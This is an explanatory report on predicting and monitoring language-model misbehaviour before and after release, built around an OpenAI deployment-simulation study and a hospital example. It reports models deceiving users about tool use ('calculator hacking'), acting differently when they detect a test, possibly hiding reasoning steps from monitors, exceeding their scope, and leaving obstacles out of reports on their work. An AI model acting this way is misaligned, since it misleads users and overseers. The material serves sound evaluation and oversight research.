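The best evidence that the gap can narrow comes from tests built on real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once people used it, for instance by producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving a user about its tools. The method works as follows:

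1. The team picks a random user message from recent conversations with the old model and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. A grading model checks the reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of flagged replies becomes the forecast.
4. After release, the same grading model checks real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

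Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and real messages are less likely to give a test away than invented ones.

The researchers compared their forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the usual tests did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. These figures cover only forbidden content, because the usual tests did not include the other categories. Across all categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

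The simulation was less impressive at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared it with a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was no lower. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where the rate had changed less. The method would therefore help a company most when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is also when a good forecast matters most.

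The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed one likely cause, the use of a separate system to generate the simulated replies.

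The researchers could also use the simulated replies to look for new problems. In a retrospective test, their automated search found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This suggests OpenAI could have caught the fault before release, but that is only one example, and the fault was fairly common.

All this evidence comes from the company that made the models. The researchers finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, which reduces concern about hindsight, but they had changed the method after the model's release. The forecasts also assume that people will use the new model as they used the old one. If the new model can do something the old one couldn't, such as control a computer, old conversations contain few requests for that.

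Simulations are also unlikely to include very rare failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest estimating such risks with a form of importance sampling, as is done in simulated traffic.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is harder to test in simulation than a chatbot because its next step depends on what its tools return. A hospital can't let an untested agent book real scans to find out whether it books the wrong ones, so it needs a test booking system. But if that system always reports success, the hospital won't learn what the agent does when a slot is taken.

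Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with its coding agent. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judging model one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. The judging model picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, so it could no longer tell them apart. A human expert or a better judging model might still have noticed differences.

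OpenAI has since used such a simulation as evidence for a release. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model when it came out in September 2026, OpenAI reports running the model on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the company's Sol model. This is evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on the work OpenAI's programmers do, but the result may not carry over to a hospital, where staff would give it very different tasks.

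### Monitoring real conversations with a grading model

After release, there are too many conversations for people to read, so companies use models to grade them. OpenAI does this for all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. A hospital could grade a random sample instead.

The grading model makes mistakes too, so the hospital has to correct the share of flagged answers, just as it can work back from the number of alerts to how common the condition is. Suppose the grading model flags 3% of the assistant's answers, and earlier checks showed a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. If $p$ is the true error rate, then

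$$0.80p + 0.02(1 - p) = 0.03 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{0.03 - 0.02}{0.80 - 0.02} \approx 1.3\%$$

Most of the flags are false. If the specificity were 0.97, false flags would account for the whole 3% of answers flagged, and the estimated error rate would be zero. If it were 0.99, the estimate would be 2.5%. To measure a specificity of 0.98 to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to check nearly 19,000 correct answers.

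Having people read the flagged answers takes much less work. In a sample of 10,000, the grading model flags 300, and doctors who read them would find about 103 real errors. Dividing by the model's sensitivity of 0.80 gives about 128 errors in the whole sample, or 1.3%. This estimate doesn't require the specificity, and although it still depends on the sensitivity, it does so less strongly. If the sensitivity were really 0.60, the true rate would be 1.7%.

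The doctors should also read some answers that the grading model did not flag, since it may consistently miss one kind of error. For example, a grading model trained on data similar to the assistant's may accept the same false claim about a drug, which only a person or an outside source would then catch. The doctors would need to read many unflagged answers to find a few errors, because all 9,700 contain only about 26, and a random sample of 1,000 would include two or three.

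Williams and colleagues used the same grading models before and after release, which makes the two rates comparable but does not show that either is correct. Suppose a grading model catches every real case of some misbehaviour but also wrongly flags 100 replies in 100,000. If the true rate rises from 5 to 50 per 100,000, the measured rate rises only from about 105 to 150. The tenfold increase looks like an increase of less than 50%, and a forecast of 150 would seem perfect even though the true rate is 50. For some kinds of deception, the grading models also rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This method will stop working if future models leave important steps out of that reasoning.

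A change in the measured rate may be unrelated to a new model. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI had changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, and people's use may also have changed. If the hospital compared only the week before an update with the week after, it could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new version. Running both versions on the same questions, as in a search for regressions, avoids this.

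### Protecting the people in the conversations

Conversations with a hospital assistant may include names, diagnoses and complaints about colleagues. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details automatically and published only totals. They used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies had built on the models. The hospital's assistant would be such a product, so OpenAI's published rates may be a poor guide to it.

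Leaving out people who refuse monitoring can also bias the result, since they may well ask about more sensitive matters. If 60% of staff agree to monitoring and the assistant gets 1% of their questions wrong but 4% of everyone else's, the hospital would measure an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 2.2%. The hospital could instead run the grading model on every conversation inside its own network and let only counts leave it. To stop anyone from recognising a colleague, it might hide any category with fewer than 20 conversations, but that would also hide a new and dangerous kind of error until it had appeared in 20 conversations.

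Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to its release. They had three newer models each answer 100,000 of these conversations. Their predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time. Their forecasts of exact rates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Outsiders can therefore roughly check a company's claims, at least for ordinary chat. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others, because its contributors were using ChatGPT.

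Companies also publish comparisons of their fixed tests with real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. Such a test can help a company choose between two models, but it would overstate how often either one ignores a warning.

### How internal tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

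Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that in late September OpenAI held back the model, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after internal tests found problems with safety and with how it handled tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. An agent with these faults might book a scan nobody asked for and leave it out of its report.

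This shows that tests before release can change a commercially important decision. It is harder to establish whether the decision was right, because the public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so there is no record of real use to compare with the test results. OpenAI's explanation also contains no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or what score would have been enough.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, and published its report on the model's safety tests, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. According to the main results, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported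 on its work, yet it released GPT-6.2 with a weakness in the same area. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, since the quoted results compare it only with GPT-6. Thezvi argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

Errors in running the tests can also affect a release decision. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the test wrongly. Williams and colleagues recommend that companies publish their forecasts of misbehaviour before a release and the measured rates afterwards. If OpenAI also said in advance what rates would lead it to hold back a model, outsiders could check whether it kept to those limits.
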